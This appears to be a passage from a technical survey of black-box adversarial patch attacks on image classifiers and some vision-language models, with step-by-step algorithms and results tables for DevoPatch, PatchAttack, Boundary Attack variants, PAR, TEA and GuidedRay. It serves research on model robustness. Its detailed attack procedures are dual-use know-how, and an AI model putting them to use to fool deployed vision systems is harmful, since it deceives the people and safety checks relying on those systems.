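Position also affects what people look at, but the evidence is indirect. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020), Tong, Guo and colleagues argue that visible changes to the foreground arouse more suspicion than changes to the background. They measured salience with DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people look, and they added patterns of noise rather than pasted objects. In *Change Blindness in 3D Virtual Reality* (2015), people needed more repetitions to notice changes to background objects, but they were looking around virtual rooms, not at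 photographs.

Neither result means that a lion's face would go unnoticed in the background. Tong and colleagues base their argument on a theory that people look first at regions that differ from their surroundings, as a face on a plain wall does. Putting the face over the bottle avoids adding a second object elsewhere, but if the patch covers enough of the bottle, a person may no longer call it a water bottle either.

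## Searching for the smallest patch that changes the label

Diehl and colleagues stopped at the first of their 50 random candidates that got the target label, since refinement would fade the patch anyway. Other attacks leave the patch in the final picture at full strength and search for the smallest one that works. They minimise area instead of ℓ2 distance:

minimise ‖x_adv − x‖₀ subject to f(x_adv) = t.

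The subscript 0 stands for the number of changed pixels. A pixel counts the same whether it changes slightly or turns from black to white, so a faint patch has no advantage over a distinct one.

### How DevoPatch encodes and shrinks a patch

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced DevoPatch, which carries out this search using only the model's predicted labels. The attacker takes one target-class image and copies a rectangle of it, without resizing, to the same position in the image under attack. The blending mask is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, so the patch has hard edges. For example, a lion's face copied from the upper left of its photograph would appear at the upper left of a water bottle photograph, at the same size.

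The attacker therefore only has to choose four integers, for the top, left, bottom and right edges of the rectangle. A 224 × 224 image has about 624 million such rectangles, which is too many to try them all, but the search is much simpler than one over 150,528 separate pixel values.

DevoPatch sets each candidate's fitness to the patch's area if the classifier returns the target label, and to infinity otherwise. Successful patches all produce the same label, but the attacker can rank them by area without querying the classifier again.

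The search uses differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and combines them to make new ones. It has four steps:

1. Find ten starting rectangles that get the target label. The top edge lies at random in the top 35 per cent of the picture and the bottom edge in the bottom 35 per cent, and the same rule applies to the sides. If about ten tries fail, use practically the whole target-class image.
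2. Take the smallest rectangle in the population and add to its coordinates the difference between two others.
3. Add −1, 0 or 1 at random to each coordinate.
4. Query the classifier. If the new rectangle gets the target label and is smaller than the largest one in the population, it replaces that one. Return to step 2.

For example, suppose the smallest rectangle runs from row 60 to row 150 and from column 50 to column 140, an area of 8,100 pixels. Two other rectangles differ by +5 at the top, −3 at the left, −8 at the bottom and +2 at the right. Adding these differences to the smallest rectangle's edges gives a new rectangle from row 65 to row 142 and from column 47 to column 142, which has 7,315 pixels before the random adjustment. The steps are large while the rectangles differ a lot, and the steps shrink to about one pixel as the rectangles converge.

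### Patch areas under label-only access

Chen and colleagues tested DevoPatch with 1,000 ImageNet photographs on three networks: ResNet-152, a CNN; ViT-B, a vision transformer; and Mixer-B, which, like ViT-B, divides the picture into squares but uses simpler layers to combine them.

| Network | Untargeted: average area | Untargeted: queries | Targeted: average area | Targeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
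| ResNet-152 | 10.0% | 1,350 | 23.8% | 1,262 |
| ViT-B | 13.8% | 1,314 | 26.0% | 1,257 |
| Mixer-B | 14.8% | 1,337 | 25.5% | 1,275 |

The success rate was 100 per cent in every test, but the design nearly guarantees this because the whole target-class image already has the target label. The patch's area is therefore the more meaningful result. The query figures count how many queries the search took to reach its smallest patch, though it had found a larger successful patch long before that.

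Chen and colleagues describe about 25 per cent as a lower bound on the area that a targeted label-only attack requires, but it seems to be an upper bound. A successful patch shows that its area is enough, and a better search might find a smaller one. In their own tests, multiplying the difference in step 2 by four reduced the average area on ResNet-152 from 23.8 to 21.2 per cent, using about 6,900 queries. Tripling the population also made the patches smaller and roughly tripled the number of queries.

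The fixed scale probably makes the patches larger too. A search at fixed scale has to copy a lion that fills its photograph at full size, while Diehl and colleagues could shrink it first. With a typical difference of 0.3 per pixel value, a patch covering 23.8 per cent of the picture has an ℓ2 distance nearly three times the success threshold. Diehl and colleagues' lion patch was only slightly over the threshold, though one published example can't be fairly compared with an average over 1,000 pictures.

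Changing the target-class images had little effect on the average. Five random selections gave averages of 22.2 to 23.8 per cent. In a smaller test on ResNet-152, photographs from the internet gave 25.6 per cent and ImageNet photographs gave 24.1 per cent.

Changing the fitness measure had a slightly larger effect. When Chen and colleagues used ℓ2 distance instead of area, the average patch on ResNet-152 grew from 23.8 to 25.8 per cent. They suggest that ℓ2 distance steered the search towards places where the two photographs already looked alike, and the search got stuck there.

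Targeted patches cut from photographs transferred between unrelated networks more often than optimised patches did, but not reliably. A patch found on one of the three networks produced the target label on another in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 0.2 per cent for patches optimised with gradients in the same positions. The search shrinks each patch until it barely works on one network, so a larger piece might transfer more often.

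### What confidence values add

An attacker with score access can tell whether a patch is improving before the label changes. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) used these scores for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The researchers first used the VGG-19 network to extract textures from ImageNet training photographs and generated 30 texture images for each class. A small neural network then chose a position in the attacked image, one of the 30 textures, and the part of that texture to copy.

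The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class. If one patch isn't enough, the program keeps it and searches for another, up to ten patches in the targeted tests.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, used random search with a single patch of fixed size. The patch starts as a jumble of coloured squares and contains nothing from a photograph. At each step, the attacker either moves it or repaints a small part of it, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. For a targeted attack, the loss is

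L = −f_t(x) + log Σ_r exp(f_r(x)),

where f_r is the classifier's raw score for class r. L falls as the classifier's confidence in the target class t rises. The moves become shorter and the repainted areas smaller as the search goes on.

The table compares targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs. The first row is for ResNet-152 and the others are for ResNet-50. The areas for PatchAttack are totals over all patches in a picture.

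| Attack | Access | Average area | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevoPatch | Labels | 23.8% | 100% | 1,262 |
| PatchAttack, patches of 10% | Scores | 15.4% | 100% | 3,747 |
| PatchAttack, patches of 4% | Scores | 10.0% | 99.7% | 8,643 |
| PatchAttack, patches of 2% | Scores | 7.8% | 97.6% | 15,728 |
| Sparse-RS, 40 × 40 pixels | Scores | 3.2% | 55.6% | 30,290 |

The attacks that used the model's scores produced smaller patches but needed more queries. Within PatchAttack, smaller pieces reduced the total area but required more queries, because it had to place about four pieces, each covering 2 per cent of the image, instead of one or two covering 10 per cent each. The average for Sparse-RS includes failed attempts, which used the full budget of 50,000 queries. Sparse-RS did better on VGG-16, with a success rate of 72.7 per cent and an average of 22,912 queries.

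The attacks have different goals and limits, and Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) warn in *Back in Black* that such differences can invalidate comparisons between papers. A test by Chen and colleagues isolates the effect of the scores better. They ran PatchAttack and Sparse-RS on ResNet-152 with labels only, with patches covering 24.1 per cent of the picture. So that the attacks could run, they converted each label into artificial scores that gave the returned class about 0.9. PatchAttack still succeeded on 82.0 per cent of pictures, using 12,614 queries on average, but Sparse-RS succeeded on only 0.1 per cent.

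The artificial scores change only when the label does, so they don't help random search. PatchAttack is less affected because its textures already contain evidence for the target class. An attacker who sees only labels can make up for some of the missing information by starting with the right content, as DevoPatch does with a photograph.

### How small a patch can be

An attack can fail even when the patch is large enough, because the search may miss a pattern that would have worked. Croce and colleagues also ran an attack with full access to the model, using patches of 40 × 40 pixels on ResNet-50. It succeeded on 94.8 per cent of pictures, compared with 55.6 per cent for their own attack, which used only the model's scores. So for most of these pictures, a pattern covering 3.2 per cent of the image was enough to produce the target label. These patterns were optimised, and a piece of a lion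 photograph would probably have to be larger.

If any wrong label counts, a well-chosen position can largely make up for a smaller patch. For 84 per cent of pictures, Kimhi and colleagues found at least one position where a "plate" patch 50 pixels wide changed ResNet-50's label. The share was 79 per cent at 25 pixels and 69 per cent at 10 pixels. The 10-pixel patch covers only 0.2 per cent of the picture, but its grid has more than 11,000 positions, so a tester could use most of a 15,000-query budget on one picture before finding a position that works.

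Some models fail with even smaller patches. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) tested models that classify a picture by matching it to captions. They changed a block of 4 × 4 pixels, using the models' scores and a budget of 30,000 queries. On ALIGN, which has a convolutional image encoder, a block covering 0.02 per cent of the image produced the target label for 74 per cent of pictures. On CLIP, with a vision transformer, the rate was about 50 per cent. They tested only 100 pictures per model and changed them after resizing, which gives an attacker more precise control than submitting an ordinary picture.

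More recent tests also show that the useful size depends on the model and the task. *InfraPatch* (2026) reports targeted attacks with optimised grey patches on two vision-language models adapted to infrared pictures:

| Model | About 3% of the picture | About 5% | About 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.7% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 76.7% | 86.0% | 89.7% |

With patches larger than 3 per cent, the attack success rate had little room to rise on CLIP, but it rose by 13 percentage points on BLIP-2, which generates text. On the robot-control model OpenVLA, a full-access attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) had modest success with patches of up to 1 per cent, but its success rate reached 77 per cent with 2 per cent patches and 99 per cent with 5 per cent patches.

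An attacker can also start with a small patch and enlarge it only when progress stalls. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes such an attack on object detectors, which uses scores to improve the patch's position and texture before enlarging it. The attack suppressed the detector's original top class on 77.5 per cent of images, with a median of 49 queries and a patch area of 8.3 per cent. Suppressing a class is easier than producing a chosen label, so the low query count doesn't apply to targeted attacks.

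### Why targeted attacks need larger patches

DevoPatch needed about 2.4 times as much patch area for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones on ResNet-152, and 1.9 times as much on ViT-B. PatchAttack, using pieces of 4 per cent of the image each, covered an average of 5.1 per cent of the image in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and 10.0 per cent in targeted ones. Croce and colleagues gave their targeted patches four times the area of their untargeted ones, but the targeted attacks still succeeded less often on ResNet-50, at 55.6 per cent compared with 79.5 per cent.

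Experiments with plain colours help explain the difference. Chen and colleagues replaced the target-class image with plain white, blue, green, yellow or pink. In untargeted attacks, patches covering 14 to 15 per cent of the picture still changed nearly every label, but targeted attacks almost never succeeded. Yang and colleagues got a similar result using reinforcement learning and coloured rectangles. In untargeted attacks, the rectangles made ResNet-50 misclassify every picture while covering an average of 5.4 per cent of it. In targeted attacks, they produced the target label for only 25.9 per cent of pictures and covered an average of 18.5 per cent.

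Untargeted attacks can therefore work by hiding evidence alone, while targeted attacks usually have to add some. This also explains why vision transformers had a smaller advantage in targeted attacks. Fooling ViT-B took 38 per cent more patch area than fooling ResNet-152 in the untargeted test, but only 9 per cent more in the targeted one. Chen and colleagues suggest that dividing the picture into separate squares limits the effect of local damage. That would protect against hiding evidence more than against adding it, but the networks also differ in other ways.

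### Whether good positions lie on the object

DevoPatch can't be used to answer this question, because moving the rectangle also changes its content. The best rectangle may cover the water bottle simply because the lion was in the middle of its own photograph.

Kimhi and colleagues varied the position of a patch while keeping its content fixed. Placing a 10-pixel-wide patch over the object raised the success rate on ResNet-18 from 18 to 27 per cent, a larger relative gain than they found with bigger patches. They also compared a segmentation network's confidence that each location was part of an object with the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label when the patch was placed there. The two were strongly correlated where the segmentation confidence was above 0.2, especially for smaller patches. Placement matters more for small patches, which have to cover something important,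 because large ones have some effect almost anywhere.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, report a much larger effect for targeted attacks. On ResNet-50, their patches of 32 × 32 pixels succeeded on 97.8 per cent of pictures at the most salient point and 5.0 per cent at random positions. But on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they succeeded on 33.4 per cent at the salient point and 98.0 per cent at the centre of the picture. The patch generator was trained with patches at the salient point, which may have put other positions at a disadvantage. Training also appears to use gradients from the classifier under attack, although Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box. These results are weak evidence about where a label-only attacker should put a piece of a photograph.

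An attacker can look for important positions by covering parts of the picture and querying the model. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, divide the picture into a grid, black out one cell at a time, and measure how much the model's written answer changes. They then replace the most sensitive cells with noise and optimise it, adding cells until the attack succeeds. With a classifier that returns only a label, blacking out most single cells would leave the label "water bottle" unchanged, so the attacker could not rank them. A written answer can change by degrees, so it gives the attacker some of the information that a score would.

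## Refining the pasted image towards the original

Diehl and colleagues used a variant of Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack to fade the pasted patch. The attack treats the lion's face on the water bottle like any other difference from the original.

### One step of the Boundary Attack

Let D be the ℓ2 distance between the current image and the original. Each step of the walk has four parts:

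1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every pixel value, scale the whole set to a length of δ·D, and add it to the current image.
2. Adjust the result so that its distance from the original is D again. Parts 1 and 2 together make a sideways step, because the image has moved without getting closer or further away.
3. Move a small distance, ε·D, straight towards the original.
4. Query the classifier. If it returns the target label, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.

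The sideways step is necessary because the current image usually lies close to the decision boundary, so moving it straight towards the original would lose the "lion" label. A random sideways change sometimes makes the image look slightly more like a lion to the classifier. The move towards the original can then slightly reduce the difference across the whole image without losing the label.

Each successful step multiplies the distance to the original by 1 − ε, so a starting distance D shrinks to D·(1 − ε)^k after k successful steps. Brunner and colleagues set ε to at most 0.002. With ε at 0.002, an attacker using only these steps needs at least 887 successful ones to get from the full lion photograph, at a distance of 152.68, to below the 25.89 threshold. Starting from the image with the pasted lion patch, at 29.51, takes at least 66. In practice, a binary search between the photograph and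 the original first removes part of the larger distance, but many attempted steps fail from either starting point.

The attack by Brendel and colleagues adjusts both step sizes as it runs. It first queries the image after the sideways step alone. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of all sideways steps should keep the label, since half of all directions lie on each side of a flat surface. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, so the attack reduces δ. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how often the inward step succeeds.

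With enough queries, this simple procedure comes fairly close to matching a full-access attack. In targeted attacks on VGG-19, its median squared distance from the original was 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ per pixel value, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the Carlini and Wagner attack, a strong attack that uses gradients. The square roots of these figures put the label-only result about a third further from the original.

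### Smooth noise and the difference mask

The original attack draws its sideways steps evenly from all directions. Brunner and colleagues argued that some directions are more likely to succeed, and that an attacker should try those more often. They called such a preference a bias and tested three such biases.

The first bias is towards smooth noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but the original attack changes each value independently, which produces a fine grain. Brunner and colleagues replaced the grain with Perlin noise, a function used in computer graphics to generate natural-looking textures. Its light and dark areas extend over many pixels, so one step might darken the lion's whole eye instead of speckling it. They reasoned that smooth changes should be more robust, because blurring and other image processing easily remove fine grain.

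The second bias is a mask that concentrates the changes where the two images differ most:

M = |x_adv − x|.

Here x_adv is the current image and x is the original. The attacker multiplies the random step η by this mask, value by value, and then scales it back to its former length:

η_biased = (M·η) / ‖M·η‖₂ × ‖η‖₂.

A value that differs from the original by 0.6 therefore gets, on average, six times the change of one that differs by 0.1. The attacker recalculates the mask at every step, so the changes to an area shrink as it gets closer to the original. This avoids disturbing areas that already match, where a later step would have to undo any change.

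The third bias uses the gradient of a surrogate model, which the attacker mixes into the random step with a weight w, usually 0.5 or less. If the gradient doesn't transfer, the attack can still progress through the random part, but more slowly.

Brunner and colleagues tested these biases against an Inception-v3 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes. Each attack started from the closest available image of the target class. The table gives the percentage of attacks that got below the threshold. Brunner and colleagues reported a median number of queries only where more than half of the attacks succeeded.

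| Biases | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 17 | 33 | – |
| Smooth noise | 8 | 31 | 57 | 10,826 |
| Mask | 4 | 22 | 44 | – |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9 | 46 | 80 | 5,485 |
| Smooth noise, mask and surrogate | 10 | 48 | 85 | 5,432 |

At 15,000 queries, smooth noise alone added 24 percentage points and the mask alone added 11, but the two together added 47. The surrogate added another 5 points and saved only 53 queries at the median. Brunner and colleagues attributed this small effect to a weak surrogate, whose adversarial examples rarely transferred to Inception-v3.

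A better surrogate seems to help more. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a 2018 competition, attackers had 1,000 queries for each 64 × 64 pixel image against the five most robust models that other teams had entered. The median distance was 20.2 without biases, 15.1 with smooth noise, and 9.5 with smooth noise and gradients from two surrogates. One of the surrogates was trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The entry came second among the targeted attacks.

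How well the mask works depends on how much the two images already have in common. Brunner and colleagues found it especially effective when they turned a snowplough into a Chesapeake Bay retriever, because the two photographs had similar backgrounds. When the attack starts from the closest target-class image, whether the backgrounds are similar is a matter of luck.

### Why a pasted patch suits the mask

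An image with a pasted patch starts out identical to the original everywhere outside the patch, so M is 0 there and the sideways step has no effect. The inward step has no effect there either, because it moves each value by a fixed fraction of its difference from the original, which is zero. The pixels outside the patch therefore never change during the attack.

An opaque patch of 50 × 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, so only 2.8 per cent of the image's 268,203 dimensions are left to search. Soft edges add more dimensions, but the mask keeps changes to the edge pixels small.

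A random step of length 1, spread evenly over n values, has a typical component of 1/√n along any fixed direction. Reducing n from 268,203 to 7,500 makes this component about six times larger, so each random step would typically move about six times as far along the most useful direction if that direction lies entirely within the lion's face.

The gain is smaller if changes outside the patch are also useful. If the classifier responded equally strongly to every pixel, the mask would discard useful and useless movement at the same rate, and this advantage would vanish. The gain should be larger for a salient patch, because the evidence for "lion" is concentrated there. The other advantage remains in either case, because the attack never has to undo changes to the background.

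The mask also blocks changes that could help the attacker. A faint change to the uncovered part of the bottle might lower the classifier's confidence in "water bottle" enough for the attacker to fade the lion further. An attacker who wants the smallest possible distance from the original could switch the mask off in the final stage.

### What the pasted start saved

Diehl and colleagues tested the pasted patch on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with random target classes and Inception-v3. They kept the smooth noise and the mask but switched off the surrogate bias, so the surrogate only supplied the saliency maps. The query counts include the queries spent finding a working patch.

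| Starting point | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest target-class image | 4% | 9% | 25% | 46% | 72% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 38% | 63% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, tuned attack | 32% | 49% | 74% | 86% | 94% | 96% | 1,028 |

The main result was an 81 per cent reduction in the median number of queries, from 5,485 to 1,028. Diehl and colleagues achieved this by starting from pasted patches and tuning the attack's settings to suit them. The patches alone reduced the median by 72 per cent, to 1,541, and tuning then reduced that by a third.

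The 72 per cent figure is the fairer measure of the starting point's effect. Diehl and colleagues did not report a tuned attack from the closest target-class image, so tuning might have achieved part of the remaining saving without any patch. The first row of their table is identical to the earlier ablation's result for smooth noise and mask, and that ablation used settings chosen for full-sized photographs.

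The pasted patch helped most when the attacker had few queries. Without tuning, its lead was 25 percentage points at 500 queries and 38 points at 2,500, but only 10 points at 15,000. Some of the early successes needed no refinement, since patches such as the garter snake were already within the threshold when pasted. Diehl and colleagues don't say how many images this applied to, so the 29 per cent success rate at 500 queries can't be credited to refinement alone.

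The experiment did not separate the effect of the shorter distance from the effect of having fewer values to change. Running the attack from the same patches without the mask would have shown how much each contributed to the saving. The experiment also did not cover vision transformers, which were not yet used for image classification when Diehl and colleagues published.

### Removing the difference square by square

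The Boundary Attack shrinks the whole difference at once, so the most sensitive part of the image limits how fast it can go. If the attack would still work without the lion's mane but not with its eyes much fainter, a step that fades both will fail because of the eyes. In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called PAR, which removes the difference from one square of the image at a time.

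This refinement method was designed for vision transformers. To test how sensitive different parts of an image are to noise removal, random noise was added to a photograph until a small transformer mislabelled it. The noise was then reduced in one 16 × 16 pixel square at a time, and a binary search found the smallest fraction that kept the label wrong. This fraction is the square's sensitivity. At 0, the attacker can remove all the noise from the square, and at 1, even a slight reduction restores the correct label. Sensitivity varied widely within each image, and many squares had a value of 0.

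Measuring every square in this way would take too many queries, so PAR uses a cheaper test. It keeps two records for each square: the size of the remaining difference, and whether an attempt to remove it has already failed. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the square with the largest remaining difference among those where no attempt has failed.
2. Replace it with the corresponding square of the original image and query the classifier.
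3. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. If not, restore the square and mark it as failed.
4. When no untried square with any difference remains, halve the width of the squares and start again.

On 224 × 224 pixel images, the squares began at 56 pixels wide and ended at 7. This took an average of 203 queries on VGG-19 and 247 on ViT-S/16, a vision transformer. Starting at 14 pixels instead took 415 and 449 queries, because the attack had to clear large unimportant areas in small pieces.

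Shi and colleagues used PAR both on its own and as a first stage for other attacks. Most of their tests were untargeted and began with random noise. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance on ImageNet photographs for three attacks, alone and after PAR, with the same number of queries in both cases.

| Attack | ResNet-101, alone | ResNet-101, after PAR | ViT-S/16, alone | ViT-S/16, after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
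| Boundary Attack | 16.25 | 7.29 | 21.52 | 11.09 |
| Biased Boundary Attack, no surrogate | 9.00 | 4.89 | 13.86 | 8.83 |
| HSJA | 35.13 | 8.92 | 65.81 | 14.55 |

PAR alone reached 9.19 on ResNet-101 and 15.10 on ViT-S/16. HSJA therefore improved very little on PAR's image, while the two boundary attacks made further progress.

PAR helped at least as much on the convolutional network as on the transformer, reducing the Boundary Attack's median distance by 55 per cent on ResNet-101 and by 48 per cent on ViT-S/16. It therefore does not depend on the network dividing the image into squares. PAR needs only some parts of the difference from the original to matter more than others, and with a noisy image their importance varies a lot on either kind of network.

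A targeted test is closer to the pasted patch. Shi and colleagues started from a random photograph of the target class and attacked a network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. The photographs had a median distance of 152.3. PAR reduced this to 39.8, the Boundary Attack to 52.6 and the biased version to 67.7. All of these medians are above the 19.4 threshold for this image size. Shi and colleagues did not report targeted results for PAR followed by another attack.

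When PAR starts from a target-class photograph, it is in effect another way of cutting a patch. It replaces the grass and sky around the lion with the original picture and leaves the squares needed to keep the image classified as a lion. The attacker finds those squares with queries instead of a surrogate's saliency map, and they need not form a rectangle, whereas a DevoPatch patch does. If the difference were spread evenly over the target-class photograph, a fall from 152.3 to 39.8 would leave about 7 per cent of that photograph. The true share may well be larger, because PAR tries to remove the squares with the largest differences first.

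PAR could also trim an existing patch with few queries, although Shi and colleagues did not test this. The attack skips squares outside the patch because they already match the original. On the same grid, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels touches at most 4 squares at the largest size and at most 102 across all four sizes, so trimming it would take no more than 102 queries, a tenth of the median in the tuned 2019 attack. The Boundary Attack could then fade whatever remained, with even fewer values to search.

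### Where refinement stalls

Refinement slows as the image gets closer to the original. Far from the original, many sideways steps lead deeper into the target region, so the attack can take large inward steps. At the point of a flat boundary closest to the original, every sideways step loses the target label, because sideways steps stay on a sphere around the original and that sphere touches the target region only at that point. Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as finished when the inward step size ε has shrunk to zero.

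An attack that stops improving has not necessarily found the smallest possible change. When Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted attack ten times on one photograph, the runs ended at two clearly different patterns. Both were about equally far from the original, so it mattered little for that photograph which one a run reached. With a pasted patch, the starting point may matter more, because the mask confines each run to the patch it started with, and another of the 50 candidates might have led to a smaller change.

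An attack can also stall much earlier because its steps are too long. The original method for adjusting the steps relies on success rates, which Brunner and colleagues found too noisy to be useful within 15,000 queries. Their simpler rule shortened both steps after each failure and restored them to full length after a success or 50 failures in a row. Runs of 50 failures were common without biases but rare with smooth noise. The rule worked well early on, but after about 10,000 queries it wasted many queries by returning to long steps too often. This may be one reason the success rate of the untuned attack from pasted patches rose only from 88 to 90 per cent over its last 5,000 queries.

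The finished image also lies just inside the target region, so a very small disturbance can restore the original label. Even saving the image can do this, because an ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 levels. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding each image before they sent it to the classifier.

### Classifiers with random outputs

Rounding doesn't help if the classifier itself is unpredictable. Some defences add noise to each input, crop it at random, or switch off random parts of the network, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. Brendel and colleagues suggested that label-only attacks might be less affected by such randomness than other attacks.

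*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) found the opposite for the Boundary Attack. The researchers ran untargeted attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits and replaced 5 per cent of its answers with a different label chosen at random. The table gives the median distance on the paper's own scale. In the third column, the attacker repeated every query three times and took a majority vote.

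| Attack | No random answers | 5% random answers | 5% random answers, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.60 |
| HSJA | 0.61 | 2.16 | 0.75 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | – |

The Boundary Attack fails so badly because it treats every answer as correct. If a step goes too far and the digit would get its correct label back, the attacker should reject the step. But one answer in twenty is some other digit, and the attacker then keeps the image. After that, it rejects nearly every step that is answered correctly, and each further error makes it accept another bad step.

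Voting makes such errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If each answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, at least two out of three will be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. The attack with voting made about 27,600 decisions per image, so at that rate about 200 of them would be wrong.

Random wrong labels would do less harm to a targeted attack on ImageNet. They would almost never be "lion", so they would mostly make the attacker reject good steps and seldom keep bad ones. Random cropping or added noise would harm the attack more, because refinement takes place almost entirely near the boundary between "water bottle" and "lion", where the classifier is likely to confuse the two.

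PopSkipJump is a modified version of HSJA that replaces the ordinary binary search with an estimate of where the boundary lies and how random the answers are near it. It then works out how many queries it needs to find a reliable direction. With 5 per cent random answers, it used a median of 17,856 queries, compared with 14,270 when no answers were random. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that an attack may need a million queries at high noise levels.

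Diehl and colleagues suggested another remedy, keeping the walk a certain distance inside the target region. The label would then survive small disturbances, but the attacker would have to leave more of the lion's face in the picture.

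## Starting points that do not use a pasted patch

Diehl and colleagues used a surrogate model to choose which piece of a photograph to paste. Later attacks start in other ways, such as by reshaping a whole photograph of the target class, or by raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount.

Unless noted otherwise, the ImageNet tests below use 224 × 224 pixel images, where changing every value by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 threshold of 19.4.

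### Keeping the edges of a target-class photograph

Swaminathan and Akgün designed the Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) for attackers with fewer than about 1,000 queries. They reasoned that networks rely heavily on outlines, so the smooth areas of a photograph can change a lot before the label does. The attack has three stages:

1. Find the edges of the target-class photograph with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. Blur the result into a mask M, with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas.
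2. Move the whole picture towards the original in growing steps until a step loses the target label.
3. Pick a square window where the picture still differs a lot from the original, and move the smooth parts of that window towards the original. Repeat with windows of random size until 25 attempts in a row fail.

Each step in the second stage has the form

x_new = x_current + α·(1 − M)·(x − x_current),

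where x is the original and α is the step size. A pixel on a strong edge stays almost as it was, while a pixel in a smooth area moves by the full step. In the third stage, the change tapers off towards the window's borders so that it doesn't create new edges.

In one example, the original showed a spoonbill and the target class was "bee-eater". The second stage reduced the distance by about 20 per cent using 15 queries. The third stage ended after an average of 554 to 602 queries, depending on the network.

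TEA then passes the image to CGBA-H, an existing refinement method that searches for the decision boundary along a semicircle between the current image and the original. If the boundary is flat, the shortest line from the original meets it at a right angle, so the closest point lies on such a semicircle. CGBA-H estimates the boundary's orientation to choose the plane of the semicircle.

Across four networks, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to cut the distance between the two photographs by 60 per cent. The next fastest attack, AHA, needed 845. AHA is a random walk that chooses new steps based on its earlier successes and failures. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on ResNet-50. The last column compares TEA with CGBA-H alone. Both use the same refinement, so the difference between them comes from the starting point.

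| Queries | AHA | CGBA-H alone | TEA, then CGBA-H | Reduction from TEA's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 602 | 61.2 | 66.8 | 45.6 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 30% |
| 2,500 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 29.7 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4% |

TEA's lead over AHA had almost disappeared at 5,000 queries, and AHA was slightly ahead at 10,000. AHA then improved more slowly, so TEA's result was closer to the original image at 20,000.

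Unlike a saliency map, the Sobel filter needs no surrogate. But it marks every sharp change in brightness, including blades of grass behind a lion, so TEA may preserve background that does not affect the label. Swaminathan and Akgün did not run TEA without the edge mask, so some of the saving may come from working on one window at a time. Shi and colleagues' method, PAR, restores the original square by square without using edges. Starting from a target-class photograph, it cut the median distance by 74 per cent, though on a different network.

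### Turning photographs into sign directions

GuidedRay, the attack of Yuan and colleagues, starts from the original image and uses a target-class photograph only to decide which way to change each value:

s = sign(x_t − x).

Here x_t is the target-class photograph. The list s contains +1 where the photograph is brighter than the original and −1 where it is darker. The attacker looks for a strength r at which the classifier gives x + r·s the target label. Shifting every value by the same amount suits an ℓ∞ limit, under which strong gradient attacks often change every value by the maximum amount.

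Keeping only the signs of the differences discards most of the photograph. A value that differs by 0.01 shifts as much as one that differs by 0.6, so the result is no longer a blend of the two pictures and may never get the target label. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, signs from a target-class photograph reached the target class at one of 200 strengths in 10.1 per cent of cases, against 0.5 per cent for an unrelated photograph. The rate with target-class photographs was 11.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 38.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, also higher than with unrelated ones.

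Since most directions fail, GuidedRay tries many. It randomly crops, rotates or recolours the photograph, or adds noise to it, and computes new signs each time. To avoid a full search along every direction, it tests each one with a single query, at the strength that puts the test image as far from the original as the altered photograph is. GuidedRay keeps the direction if the classifier returns the target label and otherwise discards it, even though another strength might have worked.

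The candidates should differ from each other because similar ones tend to fail together. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 trials of 200 candidates each, grouped by how many signs differed from those of the first photograph.

| Signs that differ from the first photograph | Candidates that work | Sets with at least one that works |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38.1% | 73% |
| 26% | 39.4% | 92% |
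| 43% | 40.3% | 98% |

Individual candidates worked about equally often in all three groups, so the improvement came almost entirely from variety among the candidates. If the candidates had been independent, a set of 200 would almost never have failed. For the same reason, cutting patches from several photographs, as Diehl and colleagues did, should work better than shifting one patch by a few pixels.

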